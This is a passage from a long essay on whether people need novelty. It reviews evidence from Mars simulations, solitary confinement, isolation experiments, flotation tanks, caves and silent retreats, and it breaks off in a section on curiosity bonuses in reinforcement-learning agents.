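Purpose gives crew members more to lose by quitting and may also make monotony easier to bear. One member of CHAPEA's first crew told NASA about being "part of something greater than oneself". Leach (2016), in *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments*, argues that isolated people fail to adapt when inactivity and lack of company take the meaning out of their lives. He distinguishes places that people can learn to live in, such as polar bases and space stations, from extreme ones, where they have little or no control. Crews on simulated Mars missions have both control and meaning, so their calm is weak evidence of how people behave when they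 have neither.

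## Solitary confinement in prisons

Crews on simulated Mars missions chose their confinement, had work to do and knew when the confinement would end. Prisoners in solitary often have none of these. Solitary can also last for years, far longer than any laboratory study. If going without novelty creates a need that keeps growing, that need should be strongest in prisoners held this way. But the effect of lost novelty is hard to isolate, because solitary also restricts company, exercise, daylight and control over the day, and prison authorities do not choose at random whom to isolate.

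### Life in the cell

*Association of Restrictive Housing During Incarceration With Mortality After Release* (Brinkley-Rubinstein, Sivaraman et al., 2019) defines solitary confinement as isolating prisoners in small cells for 22 to 24 hours a day. American solitary cells usually measure 50 to 80 square feet and contain a bed, a toilet and a sink. Staff pass meals through a slot in the door, and prisoners normally exercise alone. Rules on books, radios, televisions and phone calls differ between prisons and often depend on the prisoner's behaviour.

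In 2017 about 4.5 per cent of prisoners in 43 American prison systems were in solitary, either as punishment or because officials thought they threatened others or needed protection. Most stayed for less than a year. But in 25 of the systems, more than 3,500 people had been there for over three years, two-thirds of them for over six years. The United Nations' Mandela Rules of 2015 prohibit solitary confinement for more than 15 consecutive days.

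Leach quotes Howard Rutledge, an American officer whom North Vietnam held prisoner for years. Rutledge wrote that there were no books, paper or newspapers, that the only colours were "drab grey and dirty brown", and that a prisoner could go months or years without seeing the moon, grass or flowers. He mostly lists things to look at or read, which suggests that he missed variety as well as people. He also wrote that no torture was worse than years of solitary confinement.

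### Grassian and Haney

The Boston psychiatrist Stuart Grassian published the best-known early clinical report in 1983. He had interviewed 14 men in solitary at a Massachusetts prison for a lawsuit over their conditions. They described panic, confusion, poor memory, violent thoughts they could not stop, and in some cases hallucinations. Many had become painfully sensitive to ordinary noises, such as the plumbing. Grassian argued that these symptoms formed a distinct psychiatric syndrome.

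In the early 1990s the psychologist Craig Haney interviewed 100 randomly chosen prisoners in the isolation unit at Pelican Bay, California. About nine in ten reported anxiety, and more than eight in ten reported brooding, confused thinking, oversensitivity to stimuli and withdrawal from other people. Forty-one per cent reported hallucinations.

Neither Grassian nor Haney interviewed a comparison group of ordinary prisoners, many of whom are also anxious and depressed. Grassian's prisoners were suing over their conditions. At first they tended to play down their difficulties, and he encouraged them to say more, so they may have learned what he expected to hear. Haney selected his prisoners at random, which makes his sample more representative, but they also knew what he was investigating.

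The oversensitivity to noise is the most relevant symptom here. Many of these prisoners could not bear the sound of a pipe, which a person who craves any stimulation should welcome. The soldiers at Monterey reacted to noise in the same way after four days in dark cubicles. Long deprivation may leave a person both short of stimulation and less able to tolerate it.

### The Colorado study

In 2010 Maureen O'Keefe of the Colorado prison department and her colleagues reported on about 250 men they had followed for a year. Some had gone into long-term solitary, and others had returned to ordinary units or gone to a prison for psychiatric care. Each group included men with a mental illness. About every three months, the men answered standard questionnaires about symptoms such as anxiety, depression and hostility.

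All the groups improved slightly, mostly in the first few months. The isolated men followed the same course as the others, though the team had expected them to get worse. The isolated men had more symptoms than men in ordinary units, but they already did at the first test.

Grassian, Haney and the psychiatrist Terry Kupers criticized the study's design. Men in both groups had waited in disciplinary segregation for the hearings that decided where they would go, so the first test did not measure their condition before isolation. Some men in the comparison group also returned to segregation during the year. The main results relied on what prisoners chose to report in questionnaires, and the critics argued that the prison's own records showed crises the questionnaires had missed.

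O'Keefe's group replied that they had themselves predicted harm and did not regard the results as a defence of solitary confinement. They also warned against applying the findings to harsher prisons. The Colorado prison let men earn privileges such as a television, so many participants may have had more variety than Grassian's or Haney's prisoners.

Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020), in *Shedding Light on "the Hole"*, tried to reduce the first problem by using only the first three months of the Colorado data, when the comparison men had left segregation. They also reported that ten of the mentally ill men in solitary (20 per cent) had harmed themselves or thought about it, compared with two (8 per cent) of those in ordinary units. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

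The Colorado data are evidence against a need for novelty that grows steadily over a year and causes increasing distress. They do not rule out a need that builds up within days, because the men were already in segregation when testing began. The questionnaires also measured distress, and a man can want something new to look at without becoming more depressed.

### Pooled results

An earlier meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate studies, had taken between 48 and 67 per cent of its figures on symptoms from the Colorado study alone. Luigi and colleagues combined five studies of 4,517 prisoners and gave the Colorado study the same weight as the others. They found that prisoners in solitary scored 0.45 standard deviations worse on psychological symptoms, so the average prisoner in solitary had more symptoms than about two-thirds of prisoners outside it. The difference was 0.41 standard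 deviations for anxiety and depression, 0.38 for hostility and 0.35 for psychotic symptoms.

Prisons often put people with mental illness into solitary, which could produce a difference in mental health between isolated prisoners and others even if solitary did no harm. Luigi and colleagues thought this explained only part of the difference, because the overall difference grew to 0.51 when they removed a study whose participants all had a mental illness. But removing one study does not make the groups compared in the other studies alike, and several of the studies controlled for little or nothing.

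Studies that followed prisoners over time have had mixed results. In Denmark, prisoners awaiting trial in solitary remained depressed over three months, while those outside solitary improved. In Canada, prisoners improved over two months both in solitary and in ordinary units. Peter Suedfeld, who had tested persuasion on isolated Princeton students, found no general difference in depression, anxiety or hostility between prisoners with and without experience of solitary. But those who had spent longer in solitary were more hostile, and some minded the attitude of the staff as much as the isolation. Luigi and colleagues could not test whether longer stays did more harm, because many studies did not record how long prisoners spent in solitary.

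### Self-harm and death

The largest studies used prison records, which do not depend on prisoners' descriptions of their moods.

| Where | Prisoners | Outcome | Risk for those who had been in solitary |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City jails | 134,188 | Self-harm in jail | Odds about 7 to 10 times higher |
| North Carolina | 229,274 | Suicide in the year after release | 1.78 times higher |
| North Carolina | 229,274 | Death from any cause in the year after release | 1.24 times higher |
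| Denmark | 13,776 | Death from suicide, accident or violence within five years of release | 2.34 times higher |

The New York range comes from two reviews of the same 2014 study by Fatos Kaba and colleagues. Luigi and colleagues give 6.89, while the 2025 review *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* gives 10.15, probably because the reviewers used different analyses from the study. Favril, Yu and colleagues (2020) pooled studies from many countries in *Risk factors for self-harm in prison* and found that prisoners in solitary had 5.6 times the odds of self-harm.

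In North Carolina, 57 people who had been in solitary killed themselves in the year after release, or about 48 per 100,000 a year. Among people who had never been in solitary, 86 did, or about 36 per 100,000. The difference in the table is larger because it is adjusted for age, sentence and other differences between the groups. Compared with people never in solitary, those held there for more than 14 days had 1.34 times the overall risk of death, and those held for shorter stays had 1.17 times the risk. The risk of suicide was almost the same after longer and shorter stays (1.81 and 1.72 times that of people never in solitary).

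Brinkley-Rubinstein and colleagues adjusted for age, past convictions, length of sentence and mental health treatment. The Danish researchers did not adjust for mental illness, though Luigi and colleagues say in their discussion that both studies did. People sent to solitary may also be more impulsive or in more trouble than records show.

These deaths happened after release, so the people who died were not trying to escape a monotonous cell. The deaths may be evidence of lasting harm from isolation, but they are weak evidence about a novelty drive. Self-harm inside prison is more relevant because it can bring an immediate change of surroundings.

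### Canadian volunteers

In the 1960s and early 1970s, Canadian psychologists avoided the problem of selection by comparing prisoners who volunteered for a few days in solitary with other volunteers who kept to the normal routine. In 1963 Richard Walters and his colleagues reported that 20 men who had spent four days alone were more anxious than the 20 in the comparison group, but had not declined in thinking or dexterity.

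In 1972 Paul Gendreau and his colleagues reported an experiment in which they randomly assigned ten of 20 volunteers to a week in solitary. The isolated men's brain waves slowed, as they had in Zubek's volunteers. But their brains responded to flashes of light more quickly as the week went on, while the other men's responses did not change. Although slower brain waves suggest drowsiness, the quicker responses suggest that the isolated men were more ready for stimulation. In a third experiment, men who spent ten days in solitary had stress hormone levels no higher than those of men living under the normal routine.

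Random assignment makes these experiments better evidence about cause than the prison records, but they test a much milder experience. The men volunteered, the stay was short, and it was not a punishment. Luigi and colleagues excluded volunteers from their review for this kind of reason. Marazziti and colleagues conclude that the effects of deprivation depend heavily on how long it lasts and whether people chose it.

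Ordinary prison life is monotonous, which also reduces its contrast with solitary confinement. A student who enters a dark room loses far more variety than a prisoner who moves from one cell to another.

### Filling the time

Leach describes how people typically respond to enforced isolation. In the first one to three weeks, they explore their surroundings, pace, shout, bang on things and daydream. After four to six weeks, they become dejected, lose initiative and stare into space. They seem to search for stimulation at first and later to give up, as the Mars-500 crew seemed to after the simulated landing, but Leach attributes the decline to a loss of meaning. Not everyone follows this course, and some prisoners show no visible symptoms.

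Prisoners' memoirs also describe adaptation. *‘Close confinement tells very much upon a man’*, a study of memoirs from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, quotes the Irish nationalist Michael Davitt, who found the first two years of a sentence the hardest. At Millbank Prison in London, Davitt could hear Big Ben striking the quarter-hours. The chimes broke the silence in the cells, but they also reminded prisoners of life outside. Another author, the conscientious objector E. Williamson Mason, thought that a prisoner had found his salvation once his mind was free.

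These prisoners survived, could write and wanted to reform the prisons, so their experience may not be typical. If Davitt is right, though, the worst time comes near the beginning. An unmet need for novelty that kept growing should make the end worst instead. Routines and daydreams may relieve the need by supplying some variety, or prisoners may stop expecting any.

Prisoners also go to great trouble to communicate. They talk through drains and air vents, tap on walls, and pass notes between cells on string. A conversation through a drain gives a prisoner news, company, and a chance to do something that has an effect, which White thought people wanted.

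In July 2011 prisoners in the Pelican Bay isolation unit began a hunger strike, which its leaders had planned partly by talking through the pipes. It spread to more than 6,000 people across California. Their main demands concerned the rules that kept people in isolation indefinitely, but they also asked for more television channels, art materials, wall calendars and correspondence courses. The list also included a weekly phone call, longer visits and permission to have one photograph taken a year.

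The strikers wanted both variety and contact, and they were willing to go hungry to improve their conditions. Few would probably have done so for the television channels alone. A list of demands is also a political document, and strikers choose items that the public will find reasonable.

### Provoking staff and getting moved

Some prisoners provoke the staff, for example by flooding a cell or refusing to return a meal tray, and officers may respond by entering in force. This breaks the monotony but risks injury and a longer stay in solitary. Haney thought that some prisoners did it to prove that they could still get a response from another person, even a hostile one. His explanation is more about contact and having an effect than about novelty, but a fight with officers provides all three. Prisoners are also often angry enough at the staff to provoke them for that reason alone.

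Self-harm, among the most drastic acts in any of the cases, can have a similar result, because staff may take the prisoner to a clinic, a hospital or an observation cell. According to the review *Public Health and Prisons*, it is also an offence or a breach of prison rules in some American states, so prisoners who hurt themselves may be punished.

The record-based studies counted acts of self-harm but did not record the reasons for them, so they cannot show how often people wanted a change of surroundings. In interview studies of prisoners generally, people most often say they hurt themselves to relieve unbearable feelings, and fewer mention wanting a transfer or a response from staff. Both staff and prisoners have reasons to misreport the motive. Staff may call an act manipulative because that makes it seem less urgent, and prisoners who want to be moved may be refused if they admit it.

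In New York jails, people who were sent to solitary were 2.1 times as likely to hurt themselves on days spent there as people who never went, and 6.6 times as likely on their other days in jail. If monotony were the direct cause, the risk should have been highest during isolation. Some people may have hurt themselves to delay or avoid being sent to solitary, which would be evidence of how much they dreaded it, but they were not yet short of novelty. Others may have been in a crisis that led both to self-harm and to the behaviour for which staff punished them.

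Observation cells are often barer than ordinary solitary cells because staff remove anything that could be dangerous. A prisoner who wants to move to one would give up books and possessions in return for frequent visits from staff. That exchange makes more sense for someone who wants attention or safety than for someone who wants variety, unless the move itself provides the variety.

A study that followed prisoners from their first day could establish whether distress came before solitary or after it. Stephenson, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental risk factors for self-harm during imprisonment*, piloted this design in an English prison for men, most of them awaiting trial. They studied 149 men, too few to separate solitary from the other risks reliably. Researchers using this design could also ask each man beforehand how much he missed variety, company and freedom, and see which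 answer best predicted self-harm.

### Ten hours without company

Experiments on short isolation show more clearly what people miss. Tomova et al. (2020) tested whether people crave company as they crave food. They scanned the brains of 40 socially active young adults on three evenings: after ten hours alone, after ten hours without food, and after an ordinary day.

On the isolation day, each person stayed in a room with an armchair, a desk and a stocked fridge. They had puzzles, drawing supplies, simple computer games and reading material that did not involve other people, but no phone, email or fiction. By the evening, 36 of the 40 felt lonelier than in the morning. Their craving for company averaged 66 out of 100, compared with 80 for food after the fast.

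Participants in the scanner looked at pictures of their favourite social activities, their favourite foods and, for comparison, flowers. The researchers focused on a midbrain region rich in dopamine cells, which responds to pictures of food when people are hungry. In the part of the midbrain most sensitive to reward and novelty, pictures of social activities produced a stronger response after isolation than after fasting, while pictures of food produced a stronger response after fasting.

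Compared with an ordinary day, neither isolation nor fasting reliably raised the brain's response to whatever the person was missing. The clearest change was a weaker response to food after the isolation day, when people could eat freely. The team concluded that going without something narrows the brain's interest to that thing. They also trained a computer program to tell food from flowers using brain activity after the fast, then tested it on brain responses to pictures of people together. It was right 54.2 per cent of the time after isolation and 53.4 per cent after an ordinary day, which is no real difference. People's own reports are therefore the strongest evidence of craving.

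The design does not separate the effects of missing company from those of missing novelty. The isolated participants spent the day in one room without their phones, while the fasting participants spent theirs at home. Participants rated their loneliness and discomfort but not their boredom, and nobody offered them anything new that did not involve people. A fourth set of pictures, showing unfamiliar places, would have tested whether they also craved novelty.

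Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, came closer to separating the two. Thirty women each spent three eight-hour days alone in the same laboratory room with similar things to do. They had meals and four half-hour calls with friends or family on one day, meals but no calls on another, and calls but no meals on the third.

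On the day without calls, the women were lonelier, wanted contact more and had less energy than on the day with both. Their desire for contact grew over the eight hours. Boredom explained only part of the loss of energy, so the lack of company probably contributed too. Still, a call from a friend also brings news, so a recorded talk by a stranger would have better tested whether the women missed the friend or the variety.

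The same researchers studied 87 people during the COVID-19 lockdowns of 2020. On days without any social contact, people felt lonelier but wanted contact less than on other days. People chose how to spend these days, so those who did not want to talk to anyone may have avoided it, which could explain the apparent conflict with the laboratory result.

### Teenagers working for rewards

*Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning* (Tomova, Towner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether isolation also makes people work harder for rewards. The researchers kept 40 people aged 16 to 19 alone for up to four hours twice, once with their phones and other devices and once without. Afterwards, participants decided whether to press a button rapidly to earn points worth 2 pence each. If they succeeded, they also saw photographs, either of people enjoying each other's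 company or of landscapes.

The teenagers decided faster after isolation without devices than after isolation with them. They chose to play most of the rounds in every condition, so the researchers used speed to measure eagerness, which is weaker evidence than a willingness to work more. The teenagers also decided faster after isolation than on a normal day, but the normal day always came first, so practice may have helped.

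Boredom rose more than loneliness during the hours without devices. But teenagers whose loneliness differed more between the two sessions also tended to differ more in speed when the reward came with pictures of people (a correlation of 0.45). The team found no such link for boredom. This suggests that the teenagers wanted company, although they did not report craving it more.

The session with devices does not isolate the effect of company either. Participants spent about half of it in touch with other people, and could spend the rest on videos, games or anything else online. The landscape pictures were a small test of non-social variety, and the link between loneliness and speed did not appear with those pictures.

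These findings may not extend to months in a cell. In the ten-hour experiment, people who were lonelier in daily life craved company less after isolation, and their midbrains responded less to pictures of it. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* interprets this as a sign that the response changes when short isolation becomes lasting loneliness. Such a change would fit the withdrawal that most of Haney's prisoners described. A long-term prisoner who no longer seeks contact or variety may once have wanted both badly.

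### Televisions, books and cellmates

Prisons sometimes supply variety without company. Many allow books in solitary, and some allow a television or tablet computer. If lack of novelty were the main problem, these should prevent much of the harm. This is hard to test because prisoners often have to earn them through good behaviour, so those who have a television may already have been coping better. A television also supplies faces and voices, and prisoners commonly describe it as a kind of company.

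The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik has lived apart from other prisoners since 2011, but with several rooms, exercise equipment, a television and a games console. In 2014 he threatened a hunger strike over demands that included a newer console and better games, but in his court cases his main complaint was the lack of contact with other people. His case is extreme, he had a strong motive to exaggerate, and he eventually lost. Still, it suggests that someone with plenty of entertainment can object to isolation and also want new games.

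Sharing a cell provides company but little variety, since the same person is there all day. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Shaoling Zhong and her colleagues found that the odds of suicide were almost seven times as high for prisoners in single cells as for those who shared. This figure overstates the value of company, because a cellmate can also raise the alarm and staff may give single cells to people they already consider difficult or at risk. Two people locked in a small cell for 23 hours a day may also become violent towards each other.

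*Association of Overcrowding and Turnover with Self-Harm in a Swiss Pre-Trial Prison* reports that self-harm in a Geneva prison rose with both overcrowding and turnover between 2011 and 2017, when the prison held an average of 177 prisoners for every 100 places. The study has only seven yearly totals, and the link with turnover could arise because newly arrived prisoners are often in crisis. Still, a crowded prison has both company and new faces, so the result shows that prisoners hurt themselves in large numbers even when they aren't short of stimulation.

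New York City's jails tried replacing solitary confinement with a treatment programme called CAPS for some prisoners with serious mental illness. These prisoners spent as much time as possible out of their cells, in individual and group sessions, and hurt themselves less than similar prisoners in punitive isolation, according to Luigi and colleagues. The programme restored company, activity, variety and medical care together. To find out how much variety contributed, a prison could give one isolation unit a changing supply of films and books and another the same amount of extra time on the phone to family, then compare requests to leave the cell, self-harm and mood.

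## Isolation that people choose

Unlike prisoners in solitary confinement, some people choose isolation. They pay to lie in a dark, silent tank, go on retreats where nobody speaks, or move into caves, and many would like to stay longer. A simple novelty drive doesn't easily explain this. If a lack of novelty worked like a lack of food, people should come out of isolation wanting variety whether or not they chose it.

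### Suedfeld against the textbooks

After his Princeton experiment, Peter Suedfeld came to believe that psychologists had misunderstood sensory deprivation. He later moved to the University of British Columbia (UBC), whose *Suedfeld's Research Involving Extreme & Unusual Environments* (2004) summarises his case. Like Orne, he blamed cues such as the panic button for volunteers' distress, and he added that early experimenters often restricted volunteers' movement, which is stressful in any room. He concluded that low stimulation is not unpleasant in itself. UBC's *Suedfeld's REST Research References* lists his 1975 essay "The benefits of boredom". With his colleague Roderick Borrie, he replaced the term "sensory deprivation" with restricted environmental stimulation technique, or REST. In 1989 he and Stanley Coren complained that introductory textbooks still presented the subject as it had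 looked in the 1950s.

*Floating Away*, an article in Discover magazine, cites a 1997 analysis of well over 1,000 descriptions of sensory deprivation, in which more than 90 per cent of people found it deeply relaxing. It also classes the conditions in the McGill University experiments as sensory overload, because the experimenters used constant light and noise. "Overload" is a strong term for the light of a lamp and the noise of a fan, though the students were certainly uncomfortable.

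Suedfeld's argument works less well for the US Army's study at Monterey. Those soldiers lay in the dark without goggles or cuffs and could walk about, yet 37 per cent asked to leave within four days. Length of stay may matter more than equipment. Hebb's students were content for the first four to eight hours, so both sides should expect an afternoon in a dark room to be relaxing.

Suedfeld also found something close to stimulus hunger. According to UBC, people in his dark rooms became more receptive to stimuli they would otherwise have found unpleasant. A person can be calm and still be more willing than usual to look at or listen to anything.

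He also used dark rooms to help people stop smoking, eat less and partly overcome a fear of snakes. The benefit to smokers fits the Monterey finding that few soldiers missed their cigarettes when nothing reminded them of smoking.

### An hour in salt water

A person in a flotation tank lies in shallow water at skin temperature, with enough dissolved Epsom salt to make the body float without effort. The first versions, in the 1950s, required a helmet and breathing tubes. Glenn Perry, working with John Lilly, designed the horizontal tank in the 1970s, and hundreds of commercial centres now sell sessions of 45 to 90 minutes.

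Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the short-term anxiolytic and antidepressant effect of Floatation-REST*, gave 50 people with anxiety disorders a single float of up to an hour. They could get out at any time, and 48 stayed to the end. Afterwards 24 said they had wanted longer, 15 thought the length was perfect and 11 had been ready to get out sooner. One of the two who left early had salt in some small cuts. Another woman had a panic attack that lasted 20 minutes, stayed in the pool and finished the hour feeling serene. Anxiety fell in all 50 people, and they all asked to float again.

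The study had no control group, so much of the fall in anxiety could have come from expectation and an hour's rest. About half the participants kept a small blue light on for almost the whole float, and their anxiety fell as much as it did for those who floated in the dark.

In *The Elicitation of Relaxation and Interoceptive Awareness Using Floatation Therapy*, people who were especially afraid of their own anxious feelings spent 90 minutes floating and, on another occasion, 90 minutes watching a film. They rated the float 32.1 and the film 21.6 on a scale from −50 to 50. The film offered far more new input, so a simple novelty drive would have led them to rate it higher.

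Hebb's theory of an optimal, middle level of arousal explains this better. Anxious people are probably above that level already and should welcome whatever lowers their arousal, much as Berlyne's rats from the noisy quarters preferred a familiar light to a new one. Feinstein and colleagues found the largest effects in the most anxious participants, as the theory predicts, although they also had the most room to improve.

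### Repeated sessions and a convincing placebo

Garland, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized controlled safety and feasibility trial of floatation-REST*, tested whether people would keep attending sessions. They randomly assigned 75 anxious and depressed adults to three groups, each offered six sessions. One group floated for an hour a week, another chose how often to float and for how long, up to two hours, and the third spent an hour a week in a reclining chair in a dim, quiet room.

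| Group (25 people each) | Left before the first session | Left by the end of the sessions | Average session |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour floats | 1 | 6 (24%) | 53 minutes |
| Floats of chosen length | 0 | 4 (16%) | 75 minutes |
| Reclining chair | 4 | 8 (32%) | 58 minutes |

More people dropped out of the chair group, but the differences between groups were well within chance. Four of the chair group's eight losses came before the sessions began, after people learned that they would not get the pool. Once the sessions began, the groups lost five, four and four people, and the researchers had to withdraw two of these because of the pandemic. Drop-out is therefore weak evidence of how well people tolerate a lack of stimulation.

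The free-choice group floated for more than an hour but well under the two hours available, and waited an average of 12 days between sessions. In all three groups, feelings such as serenity, refreshment and a silent mind weakened over the six sessions, so part of the pleasure of a first float may have been its novelty. Participants may also have become less hopeful about the treatment, which they had expected to halve their symptoms.

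The earlier Swedish trials compared floating with a waiting list. Kjellgren and Westman (2014), in *Beneficial effects of treatment with sensory isolation in flotation-tank*, gave 12 sessions to healthy employees in a trial of 65 people. Jonsson and Kjellgren (2016), in *Promising effects of treatment with flotation-REST*, did the same with 50 people who reported generalised anxiety, and the floaters' symptoms were still lower six months later. People on a waiting list get no attention and have no reason yet to expect improvement, so these trials cannot separate the effect of low stimulation from the effect of being treated.

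In *Flotation Restricted Environmental Stimulation Therapy for Chronic Pain*, Loose, Manuel and colleagues (2021) divided 99 patients in Hanover into groups that received real floating, a placebo or a place on a waiting list. The placebo group used the same tank, but with less salt and shallower water, so that they rested on the warm floor. The light stayed on, guitar music played, a cuff squeezed the leg about every four minutes, and staff asked for ratings of pain and relaxation about every ten minutes. Nobody in the placebo group suspected that it was not real flotation.

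Real floating brought no lasting benefit over the sham or the waiting list. Immediately after each session, both treated groups felt less pain and anxiety. Relaxation rose by 34 points out of 100 in the sham group and by 24 in the real floating group. Patients could stay for up to 90 minutes, and the two groups chose similar lengths, 71 minutes for real floating and 69 for the sham. So patients relaxed at least as well with music and random squeezes as without them, but they did not leave the bare tank any sooner. The heated floor may explain some of the difference in relaxation, and the groups floated at different times of year.

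Researchers are still extending the method to new groups of patients. *Reduced Environmental Stimulation Therapy (REST) in methamphetamine use disorder* (Choquette, Garland and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with people dependent on methamphetamine.

None of these sessions lasted longer than two hours, so a need that takes half a day to appear would not show up in them. The trials refute only the idea that low stimulation is unpleasant from the start.

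### What floaters find inside

People who enjoy an hour with little sensory stimulation might have stopped needing novelty, or they might be finding it in their own thoughts and sensations. For *The micro-phenomenology of Floatation-REST*, Hruby, Wittmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in detail immediately after an hour-long float. Each had already floated at least twice for the study, so that the tank would no longer be new to them.

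Their answers support both ideas. About half described fewer thoughts, and a few had none. Attention drifted without a target, and time seemed to slow or stop. But most also saw something, such as points of light, a glowing body, colours or blurred pictures. A person with no thoughts seems to need nothing new, while someone watching pictures form is still getting novelty. Some reported both experiences in the same session.

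All 14 interviewees practised meditation, yoga or something similar. The interviewers asked them to choose a striking moment to describe, so someone who spent the hour thinking about everyday matters would have had less to describe.

### Alone in a cave

Michel Siffre, a French geologist, entered Midnight Cave in Texas in February 1972 and stayed for more than six months to find out how the body keeps time without clocks or sunlight. He lived in a tent, telephoned his team on the surface when he woke and when he went to bed, and repeated the same tests day after day. His record player broke, and mildew ruined his books and magazines. In a 1975 account for National Geographic, he wrote that after about 80 days he thought about killing himself and making it look like an accident. Later he tried to befriend a mouse, but killed it by mistake while trying to catch it.

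Siffre chose his isolation, had a purpose and knew it would end, so these conditions do not guarantee contentment. He had also lost access to new things to read and hear, which makes him one of the better cases for an unmet novelty drive. The mouse suggests he was lonely too. He did not ask to leave, and he went underground again in 1999, at 60, for about two months.

Beatriz Flamini, a Spanish mountaineer, spent 500 days alone in a cave near Motril, in southern Spain, from November 2021 to April 2023, except for about a week when a technical fault forced her to the surface. She spent that week alone in a tent. Helpers delivered food without meeting her. When they came to fetch her, she had not finished her book, and she told reporters that she had not wanted to come out.

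Flamini read about 60 books, roughly one every eight days, and also drew, knitted, exercised and filmed herself, so she had novelty even though she went without company and news. She also described a plague of flies and hearing things that were not there. This is the account of one exceptionally self-reliant person, given at a press conference after she had completed a feat.

In the Deep Time project, the explorer Christian Clot and 14 other people spent 40 days in the Lombrives cave in the French Pyrenees in spring 2021, without clocks, phones or daylight. At the end, about two-thirds of them said they would have liked to stay a little longer, mainly to finish group projects. One man said he had sometimes felt a powerful urge to leave.

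This group had company, a large unfamiliar cave to explore and work that they cared about, so their wish to stay isn't evidence against a novelty drive. Their wish also fits White's idea that people want to have an effect on their surroundings. Marazziti and colleagues report that experienced cavers' cortisol rises before they enter a cave and falls as they get used to it, so they seem to find the prospect of entering a cave harder than being in one.

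Flamini guessed that she had been underground for 160 to 170 days, and most of the Deep Time group guessed about 30. Underestimating time in isolation isn't necessarily a sign of contentment. Although the soldiers who quit at Monterey had overestimated their time there, Siffre fell weeks behind the calendar while in despair. People without clocks often stay awake for far longer than a normal day, so anyone who counts sleeps will count too few days.

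### Silent retreats

A typical silent retreat lasts about ten days. Participants meditate for up to ten hours a day and give up conversation, phones, books and writing. They have food, light and other people nearby, but little changes from one day to the next, so a retreat is a purer test of monotony than Flamini's stay in the cave.

Reliable figures on who leaves early are scarce because most researchers study the people who finish. Organisers often turn away applicants with a serious psychiatric history and ask everyone else to promise to stay, so even a low drop-out rate would show little.

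The evidence on harm is better. In 1992 the psychologist Deane Shapiro reported on 27 long-term meditators who attended a retreat. Seventeen described at least one bad effect of meditating, and two had severe ones, though more people reported benefits than harms. In 2019 Marco Schlosser and colleagues surveyed 1,232 regular meditators, and about a quarter had had a particularly unpleasant experience, such as fear, that they attributed to meditation. Such experiences were more common among people who had been on a retreat and those prone to repetitive negative thinking. The survey cannot show that retreats cause these experiences, since people who are already troubled may be more likely to go on one.

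The link with repetitive thinking matters because someone whose mind returns to the same worries gets very little novelty from it, and ten silent days leave nothing else to attend to. Other people's minds supply more novelty. One meditator whom Lindahl and colleagues interviewed found during a retreat that when he pictured a beach, he could see the details of the trees and hear birds, as if he were there. But he had seven years' practice, and nearly half of the people in that study were meditation teachers.

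### Telling a quiet need from an inner supply

A person who is content in a dark room may have lost the need for novelty, or may be meeting it with daydreams, mental images and plans. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by giving the person a dull task that keeps their mind busy.

1. Volunteers spend a day or more in isolation.
2. They can then press a button to see Jones's unpredictable coloured lights, at a price that rises with each press.
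3. Half of them must also repeat a random digit aloud every second or two, which leaves little room for daydreaming.
4. People who have spent the day normally do the same, to show how much the digits alone increase pressing.

If the need for novelty has subsided, the isolated volunteers should press little whether or not they are repeating digits. If they have been meeting that need with their own thoughts, those repeating digits should press much more than those who are not, and the difference should be larger than among people who were never isolated.

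The same button could show what each feature of chosen isolation contributes.

| Condition | What it probably does | Comparison to make |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Neither removes the need nor meets it, but reduces fear and gives a reason to endure | Let half the volunteers pick between two equally dull rooms and assign the rest to one |
| A known end | Makes the wait easier to bear, and supplies some novelty from within as people plan for release | Show half of them a countdown, and test them with and without the digits |
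| Something to do | Supplies novelty from outside if the work varies | Give one group the same chore daily and another a different one |
| Skill at directing thoughts | Supplies novelty from within, or quietens the need in people who can let thoughts go | Repeat the digit test with meditators and beginners |
| Expectation | Changes how people interpret the silence, perhaps without touching the need | Tell half that isolation is calming and half that it is a strain, and compare their ratings with their pressing |

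The chore comparison is the most useful one for understanding Flamini and the Deep Time group, because it would show whether they needed new things or only worthwhile ones. If people with a repetitive chore pressed as little as people with a varied one, White's explanation would be enough. The volunteers should include people who would never pay for a float or a retreat, since those who do have probably already found that silence suits them.

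## Artificial agents that run out of novelty

When a person is content in a flotation tank, we can't directly observe whether the need for novelty has subsided or daydreams are satisfying it. An artificial agent's motive is a formula written by its programmer, so we can work out what the agent will do when novelty runs out. These agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. When a task rarely gives reward, programmers often add a novelty bonus, which the program gives itself for new, surprising or informative observations. The agent learns from the sum r = e + βi, where e is the task reward, i is the bonus and β is the bonus's weight.

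### Three bonuses in an exhausted world

The simplest novelty bonus depends on how many times the agent has visited a state. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives two common versions, in which the bonus for the Nth visit is 1/N or 1/√N. Under the second, the bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. In a closed world, the bonus shrinks for every state but never reaches zero. The least visited state always has a slightly larger bonus than the others, so the agent ends up visiting all states evenly.

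A second bonus rewards prediction error. The agent trains a model to predict what it will observe next and gets a larger reward when the prediction is worse. In an orderly world, the errors and the bonus shrink as the model learns, but if something in the world is truly random, the errors there persist, so the agent keeps getting the bonus.

The third bonus rewards learning progress, which is how much the agent's predictions have improved. Random noise produces no bonus because practice can't improve predictions of it.

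| Bonus | Orderly world, fully explored | The same world with a source of random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | Fades, never quite to zero | Keeps paying if every noisy picture counts as a new state |
| Prediction error | Fades to nothing | Keeps paying, so the agent locks on to the noise |
| Learning progress | Stops | Stops |

In 1991, the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding agents for prediction error. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), unpredictable noise soon proved to be a problem, and he responded the same year by rewarding only errors that shrink over time.

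### The noisy television

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. Although the agents weren't rewarded for points, the best version outscored an agent acting at random in about three-quarters of the Atari games. The agents learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start, which they could already predict. When curious agents played both sides of Pong, the rallies grew so long that the game emulator malfunctioned.

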